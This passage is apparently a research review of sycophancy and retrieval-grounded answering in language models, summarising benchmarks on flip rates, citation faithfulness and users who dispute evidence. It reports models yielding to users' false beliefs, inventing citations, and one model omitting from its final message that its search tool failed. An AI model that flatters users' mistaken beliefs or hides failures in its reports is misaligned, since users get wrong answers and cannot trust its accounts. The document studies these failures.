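Wording distorts factual tests as well. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined SycEval, which had reported that models give way more often when users object before the model answers than after. But all the objections made beforehand named an alternative answer, while the milder ones made afterwards did not. When Gupta and colleagues added a named answer to the later objections, models followed the user 14 to 49 percentage points more often across five comparisons. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five. Moving the instruction about answer format from the objection to the question also raised one model's rate of giving way by 19 points and lowered another's by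 8, although the instruction's wording changed slightly too. The flaw is in the test itself, but the study used small open models, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current assistants.

The choice of questions matters just as much. Huang and Zhang asked each model every moral question 21 times beforehand to see how settled its answer was. The fairly confident opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points on average, but by 91.7 points on the ten questions where its answers had been most divided. A benchmark with more such questions would make the same model look far more sycophantic.

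A flip can also be a correction. In the arithmetic test, models traced two counters through a short program and judged whether one ended above a threshold. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite challenges, and at least 84% of those replies reached the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated an opposing opinion. Of its replies without visible working, 98% flipped under the fairly confident version of that opinion. A flip rate counts both behaviours as the same event, although the first would help an employee who questions a reimbursement total and the second would do them a disservice.

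### Why a stubborn model scores well

A model that never changes its answer has a flip rate of zero, however many mistakes it leaves uncorrected. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tests for this with 600 multiple-choice questions. If a model answers correctly, the user expresses doubt, cites an authority or suggests a wrong option. If it answers incorrectly, the user suggests the correct option. The score, correction selectivity, is the share of wrong answers that a model fixes after a correct suggestion, minus the share of right answers that it abandons after a wrong one.

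Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, reanalysed Sinha's results for seven assistants on 555 of the questions and ran three small models on the full set. The table shows five of these ten systems.

| Model | Right answers abandoned after a wrong suggestion | Wrong answers fixed after a correct suggestion | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
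| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |

GPT-4o mini looks best if only wrong suggestions are counted, but it also rejects most correct ones. SmolLM3-3B accepts every suggestion, right or wrong. GPT-4o mini is also much less resistant to other kinds of pressure. It initially answered 79.1% of questions correctly but stayed correct under all three kinds of pressure on only 29.8%. Wrong suggestions account for very little of that loss, so nearly all of it came from expressions of doubt and appeals to authority.

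These models are old, but Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in much newer ones. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but part of Opus 5's apparently lower sycophancy is a general reluctance to change its answers. When a source described as reliable made the suggestion, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though on half of the questions the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct.

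Selectivity also has a weakness. The correct suggestions in SycoBench-600 come with no more evidence than the wrong ones, so a model can tell them apart only if it recognises the right answer when someone names it. That ability is useful, but it isn't warranted updating. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, with a two-turn test that scores yielding to unsupported pressure separately from revising an answer after real evidence. For the travel assistant, this would mean comparing its response to "I'm sure it's $250" with its response to a dated memo that sets a new limit.

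### From uncertain to wrong

All of these scores sort answers into right and wrong. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, added "uncertain" as a third outcome. They asked Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite 12,165 yes/no questions from real Chinese search queries, with reasoning switched on and off. The models received no documents. Each question appeared once without a user's belief, and again with a user who thought the answer was yes or no.

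The results form a table whose three rows give the answer before the user states a belief (correct, uncertain or incorrect) and whose three columns give the answer afterwards. Each cell shows the share of answers in that row that ended up in that column. After the user stated a false belief, DeepSeek without reasoning changed 12.1% of its correct answers to incorrect and 18.4% to uncertain. Counting only the changes to incorrect would miss the larger group that became uncertain.

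In some models, uncertain answers became incorrect much more often. With reasoning on, Qwen changed 56.1% of its uncertain answers to the user's wrong answer, and Doubao changed 39.8%. Some uncertain answers might have become wrong on a second attempt anyway, but Doubao's overall results suggest that the user's belief determined which way most of them changed.

| Doubao with reasoning | Correct | Incorrect | Uncertain |
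|---|---|---|---|
| No belief stated | 62.8% | 21.1% | 16.1% |
| False belief stated | 63.0% | 31.1% | 5.9% |
| True belief stated | 73.1% | 21.8% | 5.1% |

When the user was wrong, about ten percentage points of answers shifted from uncertain to incorrect. This raised the share of wrong answers by almost half but barely changed accuracy. When the user was right, about the same share shifted from uncertain to correct.

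Missing knowledge can lead to both failures. A model that lacks a fact may invent one when the user expresses no view, and adopt the user's view when the user expresses one. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, found the same link using logic puzzles. Before applying any pressure, they tested which puzzles each model could solve. With reasoning off, eight models adopted the user's wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they could not solve, compared with 3.5% for hard puzzles they could solve.

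Yang and colleagues retested two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning at its maximum, and they no longer gave in on any of these puzzles. In the Chinese study, by contrast, reasoning made uncertain answers more likely to follow a false belief. A likely explanation is that a puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, while reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. A retrieved document can supply that fact, so retrieval should also prevent much of the agreement that comes from ignorance.

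Liu and colleagues also told the models not to accommodate the user. With reasoning off, this cut Doubao's errors under false beliefs from 21.6% to 12.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 42.1% to 37.8%, and half of its answers were "uncertain". Only Qwen became more accurate, by up to 7.2 points. An instruction that reduces agreement may therefore leave more users without an answer.

The yes/no format complicates these results, because averages over such questions can mix agreement with the user and a lean towards "no". With reasoning off, users' false beliefs lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 points on questions whose true answer was yes, but raised it by 4 to 10 points on questions whose true answer was no. Users who wrongly believed "yes" therefore made the models more likely to answer "no". Huang and Zhang similarly found that pushback tended to shift answers to yes/no questions towards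 "no", whichever way the question was phrased.

### Crossing the document with the user's belief

Yes/no questions are also limited because they have only one wrong answer, so if the user is wrong, any wrong answer from the assistant will match the user's. A question such as the hotel limit has many possible wrong answers, so a researcher can tell whether an error copies the user. The researcher chooses a plausible wrong answer to each question in advance. Shapira and colleagues, for instance, used the wrong option that another model rated most likely. The researcher then asks the assistant each question with and without the right document. In both cases, the question is asked by three users: one who states no belief, one who states the chosen wrong answer, and one who states the right answer. The document should stay the same for all three users, because the stated belief might otherwise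 change what the search finds.

The table gives invented results for 1,000 questions. Each cell shows the number of wrong answers, leaving out abstentions, and the brackets show how many of them match the wrong answer chosen in advance.

| | No belief stated | False belief stated | True belief stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 300 (50) | 480 (370) | 140 |
| Document supplied | 60 (10) | 210 (170) | 25 |

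When users state no belief, giving the assistant the document cuts errors from 300 to 60. None of the 60 is sycophantic, since nobody has suggested an answer. The 10 that match $250 do so by coincidence, perhaps because it is a common limit at other companies. Claim checking can separate figures the assistant made up from figures it misread, such as a meal allowance it reported as the hotel limit.

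When users state the false belief and the document is present, errors rise to 210, of which 170 match the belief. Ten would have matched anyway, so the excess of belief-aligned errors is

(170 − 10) / 1,000 = 16 percentage points

This estimates how much the false belief shifted the assistant's answers. Accuracy falls by only 15 points because errors that don't match the belief drop from 50 to 40.

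Without the document, the same calculation gives (370 − 50) / 1,000 = 32 points. In this example, retrieval removes 80% of the errors on neutral questions but only half of the excess. The 32 points probably overstate sycophancy, since an assistant that knows nothing about the company has some reason to give weight to an employee's claim. It has much less reason to do so when the policy is in the prompt.

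The last column shows whether an assistant is stubborn. An assistant that ignored its users would make as many errors there as with neutral users, and one that had learned to contradict them would make more. To test properly whether an assistant changes its answer when it has good reason to, the researcher would add a condition in which the user supplies new evidence, such as the dated memo.

A single accuracy score would hide most of this. On a benchmark of neutral questions, the assistant would score 94% with documents. If one user in ten stated a false belief, accuracy would be 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 79% = 92.5%, and the drop of 1.5 points would look negligible. Another assistant might read documents badly and get 210 questions wrong whatever the user believes. Both assistants would be 79% accurate with users who hold false beliefs, but the second needs better reading or retrieval, while the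 first already reads well and needs to stick to what it has read when a user disagrees.

Each cell should also include several attempts at every question. Gupta and colleagues sampled 20 replies per question because a model that gives in on a fifth of its attempts will still hold firm in its single most likely reply, so checking only that reply would show no sycophancy.

### The reliability of AI judges

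A simple text match can find "$250", but longer replies have to be read and judged, usually by another language model. Researchers test these judges by comparing their judgments with people's, often using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

AI judges do well at comparing an answer with a known fact. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human graders on 90 to 93% of answers, with a kappa of 0.82 to 0.88, and ranked four models in the same order. Yang and colleagues used two judges from different companies, which agreed on at least 95.7% of replies from each model they tested. Three human annotators agreed with the judges' shared verdict on 118 of 120 sample items. But the main analysis left out replies on which the judges disagreed, and those may be the hardest to classify.

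Judging whether a source supports a claim is harder. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, the judge and the human annotators agreed at least 77% of the time on every citation measure. *MMLongCite* (2025) found slightly lower agreement on citation precision than on citation recall, because a precision grader has to decide whether each source was necessary. Results from one dataset may also not hold for another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) reports that strong automatic scorers, including entailment models, fell to chance level on some datasets. Claude Opus 4.8 did better as a judge, ranking a supported claim above an unsupported one 73% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

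Adding more judges does not fully solve the problem. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote among judges with different thresholds still has no link to the truth, and uses reference labels to provide that link. People also disagree with one another. Gupta and colleagues' judge had a kappa of 0.70 with the majority vote of four annotators, but the annotators' average kappa with one another was only 0.63.

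The least reliable of these judges, in *PersistBench* (2026), used a broad definition of sycophancy that included tone and validation. It separated sycophantic from acceptable replies with 78% accuracy on 50 samples (kappa 0.54). Its reported precision and recall imply that it caught 25 of 31 sycophantic replies (81%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 19 acceptable ones (26%).

Errors at that rate would badly distort the crossed experiment. If a judge catches a share s of belief-aligned errors and wrongly flags a share f of all other replies, and if both shares are the same whether or not the user states a belief, then

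measured excess = (s − f) × true excess

With s = 0.81 and f = 0.26, a true excess of 16 points would be measured as about 9. With a judge that caught 95% and wrongly flagged 2%, it would be measured as about 15. The formula no longer holds if the user's stated belief also sways the judge, for example by making a confirmation of $250 look more reasonable. The measured excess could then be too high or too low, and researchers would need human labels from both the neutral and the false-belief conditions to find out which.

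## Experiments with and without retrieval and citation

Researchers were asking models neutral questions with and without documents, and counting the errors, long before they made the other comparisons in the crossed experiment. The usual name for answering from retrieved documents, retrieval-augmented generation, comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020). They joined a language model to a searchable store of text and fine-tuned the combination. The combined system set records on three question-answering tasks and wrote more specific, varied and factual text than a comparable model that relied on its weights alone.

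A year later, *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) extended the result to dialogue. Chatbots of the time invented facts regardless of their size or training data, and retrieval from Wikipedia significantly reduced these errors without making the best systems worse at conversation.

The next models were trained to cite evidence for their answers. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), a version of GPT-3, searched the web and collected quotations, which made its answers easier for human raters to check. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) supported its answers with verbatim quotations and could decline to answer when it was unsure. All of these systems are far behind current ones, so their results are weak evidence of how much retrieval and citation help today.

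### The same model with search on and off

On well-documented topics, models now make few errors without search, so search has few left to remove. OpenAI tested its GPT-5 models, released in August 2025, on three sets of questions that call for long answers. For gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives rates of 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% without web access. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0% with it. The largest drop, from 3.7% to 1.0%, was on FActScore, which asks for biographies and so depends on many small facts about individuals. The rate was higher in real conversations, where OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives 4.5% incorrect claims for the same model.

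*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to stay difficult even with search. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, many about details that seldom appear online. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. Every message told the assistant to cite sources for its factual claims.

For law, research and medicine, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each subject and sampled five claims from each answer. An automated judge looked up the cited sources, including PDFs, and checked whether they contained the claims. For programming, the judge failed a whole answer if the code relied on a package, function or argument that doesn't exist. The table gives the hallucination rates for the two models tested both with and without retrieval.

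| | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Both models are from late 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

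The rate rose with search for GPT-5.2-thinking on law and for Opus 4.5 on programming. Neither rise shows that search did harm, because each law figure rests on at most 1,500 claims and each programming figure on 600 answers, and chance alone could produce differences of two or three points. But search clearly did not help GPT-5.2-thinking with law, where reasoning had already cut the rate from 46.4% to 33.5%. This is possibly because many of the legal questions come from bar exams and require the model to apply a familiar rule to new facts, which a search result seldom does.

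Without search, gpt-5-thinking had hallucination rates between 1.1% and 3.7% on OpenAI's three tests and 64.8% on Fan and colleagues' test. The gap is due partly to harder questions and partly to the scoring. Outside programming, Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if its citation doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. A model without search has to cite from memory, so the comparison measures how well it can document a claim as well as how often it is right.

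A third comparison shows that the benefit of search depends on finding the right page. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) made factual questions harder by replacing a name with a description. For example, they would ask where Yoko Ono's spouse was born instead of where John Lennon was born. Gemini models available at the time answered 30% of such questions correctly without search and only 38% with it. The assistant has to work out whom the question is about before it can look up the fact, and searching for the question's exact words may not help with either step. Models have since become much better at this. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on the full search benchmark, which includes these questions.

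Newer documentation from developers is less useful here. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. However, the test does not separate answers with search from answers without it. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

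### Which gaps a document fills

Retrieval can supply private, rare and recent facts that a model's parametric knowledge lacks. The gains that Fan and colleagues measured come from rare facts. They used only papers published up to 2023 and guidelines available before 2023, so that the material could have been in the models' training data. Half the research questions came from papers with between 5 and 30 citations. Search helped Opus 4.5 most in research and medicine, with drops of more than 54 points in both.

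Search also narrows the accuracy gap between models that have learned many facts and models that have learned few. Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models on one set of questions from memory and on another set with a search tool. Accuracy ranged from 15.8% (Grok 4 Fast) to 76.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) from memory, and from 60.0% to 83.8% with search. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% from memory and 67.9% with search, close to the 73.2% of the much larger Claude Opus 4.5. The two sets contain different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure the effect of search. Still, the spread shrank from 61 points to 24, which suggests that a small model with a search tool can make up for much of the knowledge it lacks.

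None of these experiments measures how much search helps with recent facts, although that is the most obvious reason to search. Fan and colleagues stopped at 2023. Cheng and colleagues kept only search questions whose answers were unlikely to change within five years, so that the answer key would not go out of date. The benefit should be very large, since a model without search has no information about events after its training, but a fixed set of questions is a poor way to measure it.

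### A source that exists, supports the claim and shaped the answer

A citation lets the reader check one claim without checking the whole answer. The usefulness of that check depends on whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether the model used it to form the answer. A citation can meet any one of these conditions without meeting all three.

The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether its source exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited the academic references that ten models produced in reply to identical prompts. The share of hallucinated references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two GPT-5 models had the two lowest rates, but they also gave far fewer references, about 3,300 and 3,600, while every other model gave at least 5,400. Their rates may be lower partly because they cited only the works they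 could recall most reliably.

Checking that a source supports a claim takes more work than checking that the source exists, because someone has to read it. Fan and colleagues give the example of an answer about SimpleQA, a well-known set of short factual questions. The answer cited the correct paper but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", whereas the paper requires reference answers that do not change over time.

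The results for research questions can be used to separate two kinds of failure. The judge counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or if the source did not contain the claim. Subtracting the share of claims with a wrong reference from the overall hallucination rate therefore leaves the share that cite a real source which doesn't support them.

| Research questions | Source missing or misidentified | Real source that does not support the claim |
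|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search nearly eliminated made-up references for both models. GPT-5.2-thinking gained little else from it, and nearly half its claims still cited a real source that did not support them, the same proportion as without search. For Opus 4.5, search also halved the proportion of such claims.

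Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, paper titles appear all over the web, but a paper's details often appear only in its full text, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. A model might therefore find the right paper, read a summary and guess the rest. Second, Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopaedia-like pages, which a model can read in full, while GPT-5.2-thinking more often cited research papers.

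The judge is accurate enough to support the main contrast but not small differences. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers about research. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of judgments about content, and the students disagreed with each other on 7.5% of the content judgments. Errors at that rate could easily hide a one-point change for GPT-5.2-thinking but could hardly produce a 23-point drop for Opus 4.5.

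Reading a cited source can show whether it supports a claim, but not whether the model used it. Fan and colleagues treat a verified quotation as evidence that the model is drawing on the quoted document. This assumption is reasonable for a long verbatim quotation but weaker for a short fact, because a model can take the answer from somewhere else and then attach a passage that happens to agree. Suppose the employee writes, "The limit is $180, isn't it?" and the assistant says yes and cites the policy. The policy supports the claim, but the assistant may have taken the figure from the employee.

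A researcher can test whether a document determined the assistant's answer by changing the document. If the policy in the prompt is changed from $180 to $190 and the assistant still confirms $180, the policy did not determine the answer. The same test can detect a model that ignores its documents in favor of a different figure from its training data. Citation recall and precision compare only the finished answer with the source, so the original reply would get a perfect score whether or not the policy determined it.

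### Answering from a document in the prompt

The search experiments test two abilities at once, finding a document and using it. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, tests only the second by supplying the document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced the benchmark, and Cheng and colleagues later replaced its judges but kept its questions. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. In one example, the document is an article about a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how such robots work and what will happen to the people who do the job now.

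Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge every answer. An answer fails if even one claim that needs support lacks it. The judges also fail answers that avoid the question. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, for instance, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the report but doesn't explain the fall. The final score is the average of the two judges' pass rates. Having judges from different companies reduces the effect of a model's tendency to favour its own output.

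Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2% when Cheng and colleagues published their results in December 2025. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows AI benchmarks.

Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it scored 13 points higher when answering from memory and 20 points higher with search. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5. A model that answers better from memory or with search may therefore still add details that the document it was given does not support.

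A score of 69% does not mean that 31% of the claims were unsupported. If an answer contains 20 claims, and each has a 98% chance of being supported independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer passes is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The judges make many mistakes too. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 answers that people had already rated, and the published precision and recall are enough to calculate the counts.

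| Judge | Supported answers that it passed | Unsupported answers that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 (83%) | 35 of 68 (51%) |
| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 (73%) | 22 of 68 (32%) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about half of the answers it should have failed, and GPT-5 failed more than a quarter of those it should have passed. If the judges made errors at these rates on every model, a model whose answers were all relevant and fully supported would score only about 78%, the average of 83% and 73%, and GPT-5.2's 76% would be close to the maximum. This estimate is rough. At the rates in the table, even a model that never gave a supported answer would score 42%, yet o4-mini scored 29.3%, so either the error rates vary between models or something else lowers some scores. Evasive answers may explain part of the difference. The gap between the leading scores and 100% is not a reliable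 measure of how often the best models depart from their documents.

### Wrong, mixed and insufficient passages

FACTS Grounding treats the supplied document as correct, so an answer that repeated an outdated hotel limit would pass. Fan and colleagues likewise distinguish retrieval errors from hallucination, because they consider finding an irrelevant document a different kind of failure from inventing a fact. That distinction helps a developer decide what to fix, but the employee gets the wrong figure in both cases.

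An assistant can also make mistakes when it combines passages. Some questions require this, such as a FACTS Search item that asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. But the assistant must also know when not to combine passages. If the search returns the old and new editions of the travel policy, the assistant could combine the old limit of $180 with a new rule that lets managers approve an extra $50, and tell the employee that the maximum is $230. No edition of the policy allows that total, but a grader who checks the two parts separately would find support for both.

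In a longer conversation, the assistant's earlier mistakes become part of its input. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, but in programming they fell, probably because users moved from broad requests to small, specific fixes.

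Retrieved passages are often relevant but do not contain the answer. A search for the hotel limit might return one page with a promise to reimburse "reasonable accommodation costs" and another with the meal allowance. Joren and colleagues studied this in *Sufficient Context* (2024). They labelled retrieved text as sufficient if a reader could infer the answer from it and insufficient otherwise, and used a language model to classify responses as correct, wrong or abstaining.

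Retrieval improved accuracy overall, but it also made models abstain less often. When the retrieved text was insufficient, the stronger models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Related but inadequate passages can therefore do more harm than an empty search result, which makes it clear that information is missing. An assistant that would otherwise have declined to state the hotel limit may give a figure after retrieving passages about meals and "reasonable" costs.

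Fan and colleagues saw something similar in a separate experiment on memory, in which they asked models short questions about obscure artworks and papers and about invented ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the real ones. The researchers hypothesize that a model has no trace of an invented title but may have a faint trace of a real one, enough to prompt a guess. Insufficient passages could have the same effect by giving the model material that resembles an answer.

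How often a model abstains can matter more than its accuracy. With the same search tool, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1 answered almost the same share of FACTS Search questions correctly, 65.0% and 64.6%. But Opus 4.1 declined to answer 26.9% of the questions and GPT-4.1 only 3.7%, so Opus 4.1 answered 8.1% incorrectly and GPT-4.1 31.7%. Training can shift the balance between abstaining and answering incorrectly, as a later section explains.

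OpenAI tested what Astra does when its search tool fails by setting a task that would normally need a search and making the tool unavailable. OpenAI counted how often the model's final message didn't mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. This ratio doesn't show how common the omission was for either model, and OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour.

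### Neutral questioners

Hardly any of these experiments include a user who holds a mistaken belief. The FACTS Search questions ask only for a fact, and the people who wrote the FACTS Grounding prompts had instructions to ask about a document, not to dispute it. OpenAI's conversations with flagged errors may contain some arguments, but its two reported scores measure whether the model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. Neither measures how the model responds when the user is wrong.

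The results therefore cover only the first column of the crossed experiment. They give good reason to expect an assistant with the right policy to answer $180 when an employee asks for the limit, but they do not show how it would answer if the employee insisted on $250.

The test by Fan and colleagues comes closest, because its follow-up questions build on the conversation so far. If the assistant invents a court case in its first answer, the user's next question may assume the case is real. Even then, the false belief came from the assistant, and the user has no belief of their own to defend.

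## Experiments in which the user disputes the evidence

To test how an assistant answers an employee who insists on $250, a researcher has to keep the document fixed and change only what the user says about it. Koneru and colleagues did this with climate science. In the small models they tested, more evidence usually improved the answers when the user was neutral, but it did not reliably stop the models from giving in to a user who disputed the evidence.

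### Climate findings and a user who rejects them

The US National Climate Assessment, an expert review that Congress requires, gives each of its main findings a confidence level: very high, high, medium or low. Koneru and colleagues took 770 claims from the fourth and fifth editions and asked 19 models to identify the level the assessors had given each one. The models had publicly released weights and ranged from 0.27 billion to 32 billion parameters.

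The model saw each claim with one of four amounts of evidence: none, a summary of the supporting evidence, that summary plus a description of research gaps and uncertainties, or both of these plus the assessors' explanation of their confidence level.

The researchers combined each of these amounts with four kinds of message, making 16 conditions. The neutral message only asked for the confidence level. In the others, the user rejected the assessors' level by claiming to know the field, by doubting the rating, or by reporting that several researchers considered the evidence limited. In all three, the user named a wrong level at the opposite end of the scale, so if the assessors had chosen "high" or "very high", the user said "low".

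The table shows how often four of the models chose the right level when the user appealed to other researchers.

| Model | Claim only | Evidence summary added | Research gaps added | Confidence explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

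Mistral-7B had scored 52.9% on the bare claims when the user was neutral, so the appeal to authority eliminated nearly all its correct answers. The evidence summary restored most of them. For Gemma-3-12B, however, the summary and the research gaps lowered accuracy, which recovered only when the assessors' explanation was also included.

A description of research gaps can weaken resistance because it lists what scientists don't know without indicating how much it matters. The assessors had already taken the gaps into account when they settled on "high". A model given the gaps but not this reasoning can treat them as support for a user who says that the evidence is limited. Koneru and colleagues suggest that isolated statements of uncertainty leave more room to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. Similarly, if the travel policy gave the limit as $180 and added that hotel rates were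 under review, the employee who insists on $250 could cite the review as support.

The gaps explain only part of the pattern, though. Gemma-3-12B dropped 10.3 points when the evidence summary was added and another 4.9 when the gaps were added. Adding the gaps lowered Llama-3.1-8B by 4.6 points and Mistral-7B by 2.3, but raised Qwen2.5-7B by 2.6.

Larger models were not always better at resisting pressure from the user. When the user appealed to authority and the model had only the claim, Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-4B got every answer wrong, while Gemma-3-270M scored 54.2%, the same as with a neutral user. The smaller model was probably ignoring the user rather than resisting. The assessors rated 53.9% of the claims "high", so a model that always answered "high" would have scored almost as well. It would also have beaten Mistral-7B's score of 52.9% with a neutral user, so that score is weak evidence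 of how much climate science Mistral-7B knew.

Models also differed in their confidence when they were wrong. Koneru and colleagues numbered the four levels in order and calculated the variance of each model's probabilities over them. Gemma-3-4B's variance was between 0.073 and 0.092 in every condition, roughly the variance of a 91% probability on one level and 9% on the next. Mistral-7B's was above 0.52, which means its probabilities were spread much more widely. A developer who used low confidence as a warning might catch some of Mistral-7B's errors but would miss most of Gemma-3-4B's.

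### Agreement or obedience

Every message in which the user disputed the evidence ended with "Please rate it accordingly." Models learn to follow instructions, so a model could answer "low" either because the user had changed its assessment or because the user had told it what to answer. Accuracy falls equally in both cases. The experiment did not include disputes without that closing instruction, or messages that told the model to answer "low" without offering an opinion about the evidence. Either would have shown how much of the fall came from the instruction.

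The three kinds of pressure ("belief", "doubt" and "authority") are also less distinct than their names suggest. All three messages named the wrong level and gave the same instruction, so only the remaining words differed. In the doubt message, the user complained that the rating was too high before the model had given one. Llama-3.1-8B scored 14.7% on bare claims with the doubt message and 28.3% with the authority message. Differences in wording may explain this gap as easily as a particular susceptibility to doubt.

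When the model saw only the claim, the user's remark was the only description of the evidence in the prompt, so some movement towards the user was reasonable. Mistral-7B's 4.3% is therefore a poor measure of sycophancy, although the word of unnamed researchers would hardly justify moving from "high" to "low". The conditions that included an evidence summary are fairer tests.

The condition with the most evidence has a different problem, because the assessors' explanation uses the same standard terms as the answer options and so nearly states the answer. Adding it raised accuracy by 23 points for Mistral-7B and 36 for Gemma-3-12B, probably more because it nearly gave the answer than because the models understood the science better. This condition is still the most similar to the travel policy, which states $180 outright. The two models answered incorrectly 41% and 53% of the time in this condition,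 although some of those errors would also have occurred with a neutral user.

The results are weak evidence about the best current assistants. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and frontier models scored almost perfectly in a test on patient records, described in a later section. The format was also unusually restrictive. The model had to choose a single letter, so it could not report the assessors' level and explain why it differs from the user's, as a good assistant would.

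### One sentence from each source

Koneru and colleagues tested a short user demand against a long document. The 2026 study by Li and colleagues made the comparison more even by giving the user and the document assertions of the same form. In that study, documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 pairings of model and question set. Each question had 13 versions: one without assertions, four with a right or wrong assertion from one source, and eight with an assertion from each source, in both orders. A typical user assertion was "The answer is bank, I assume", and the matching document assertion was "The answer is bank, documents say."

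Most models preferred the document, but they were bad at rejecting false claims from either source. When a single source corrected a model's wrong answer, the model adopted the correction 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the source and question set. When a single source contradicted a right answer, the model kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time. Li and colleagues call a model impressionable if it accepts at least half of the corrections but keeps fewer than half of its right answers when the source is wrong. Between 67% and 96% of the 27 models met this definition, depending on the source and question set.

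When the user and the document contradicted each other, their effects largely cancelled out, leaving the model about as confident in the right answer as it had been with no assertions. This is acceptable for a common-sense question that the model can answer from memory, but the model can't recall a private hotel limit, so the document needs to outweigh the user's claim.

Post-training increased the document's influence on models relative to the user's. In the Llama family, the user's influence was 1.19 times the document's before post-training and 0.85 times afterwards. In Qwen3, the ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Training that teaches some deference to users can therefore teach relatively more deference to documents. These ratios don't show whether the user's influence fell or the document's rose.

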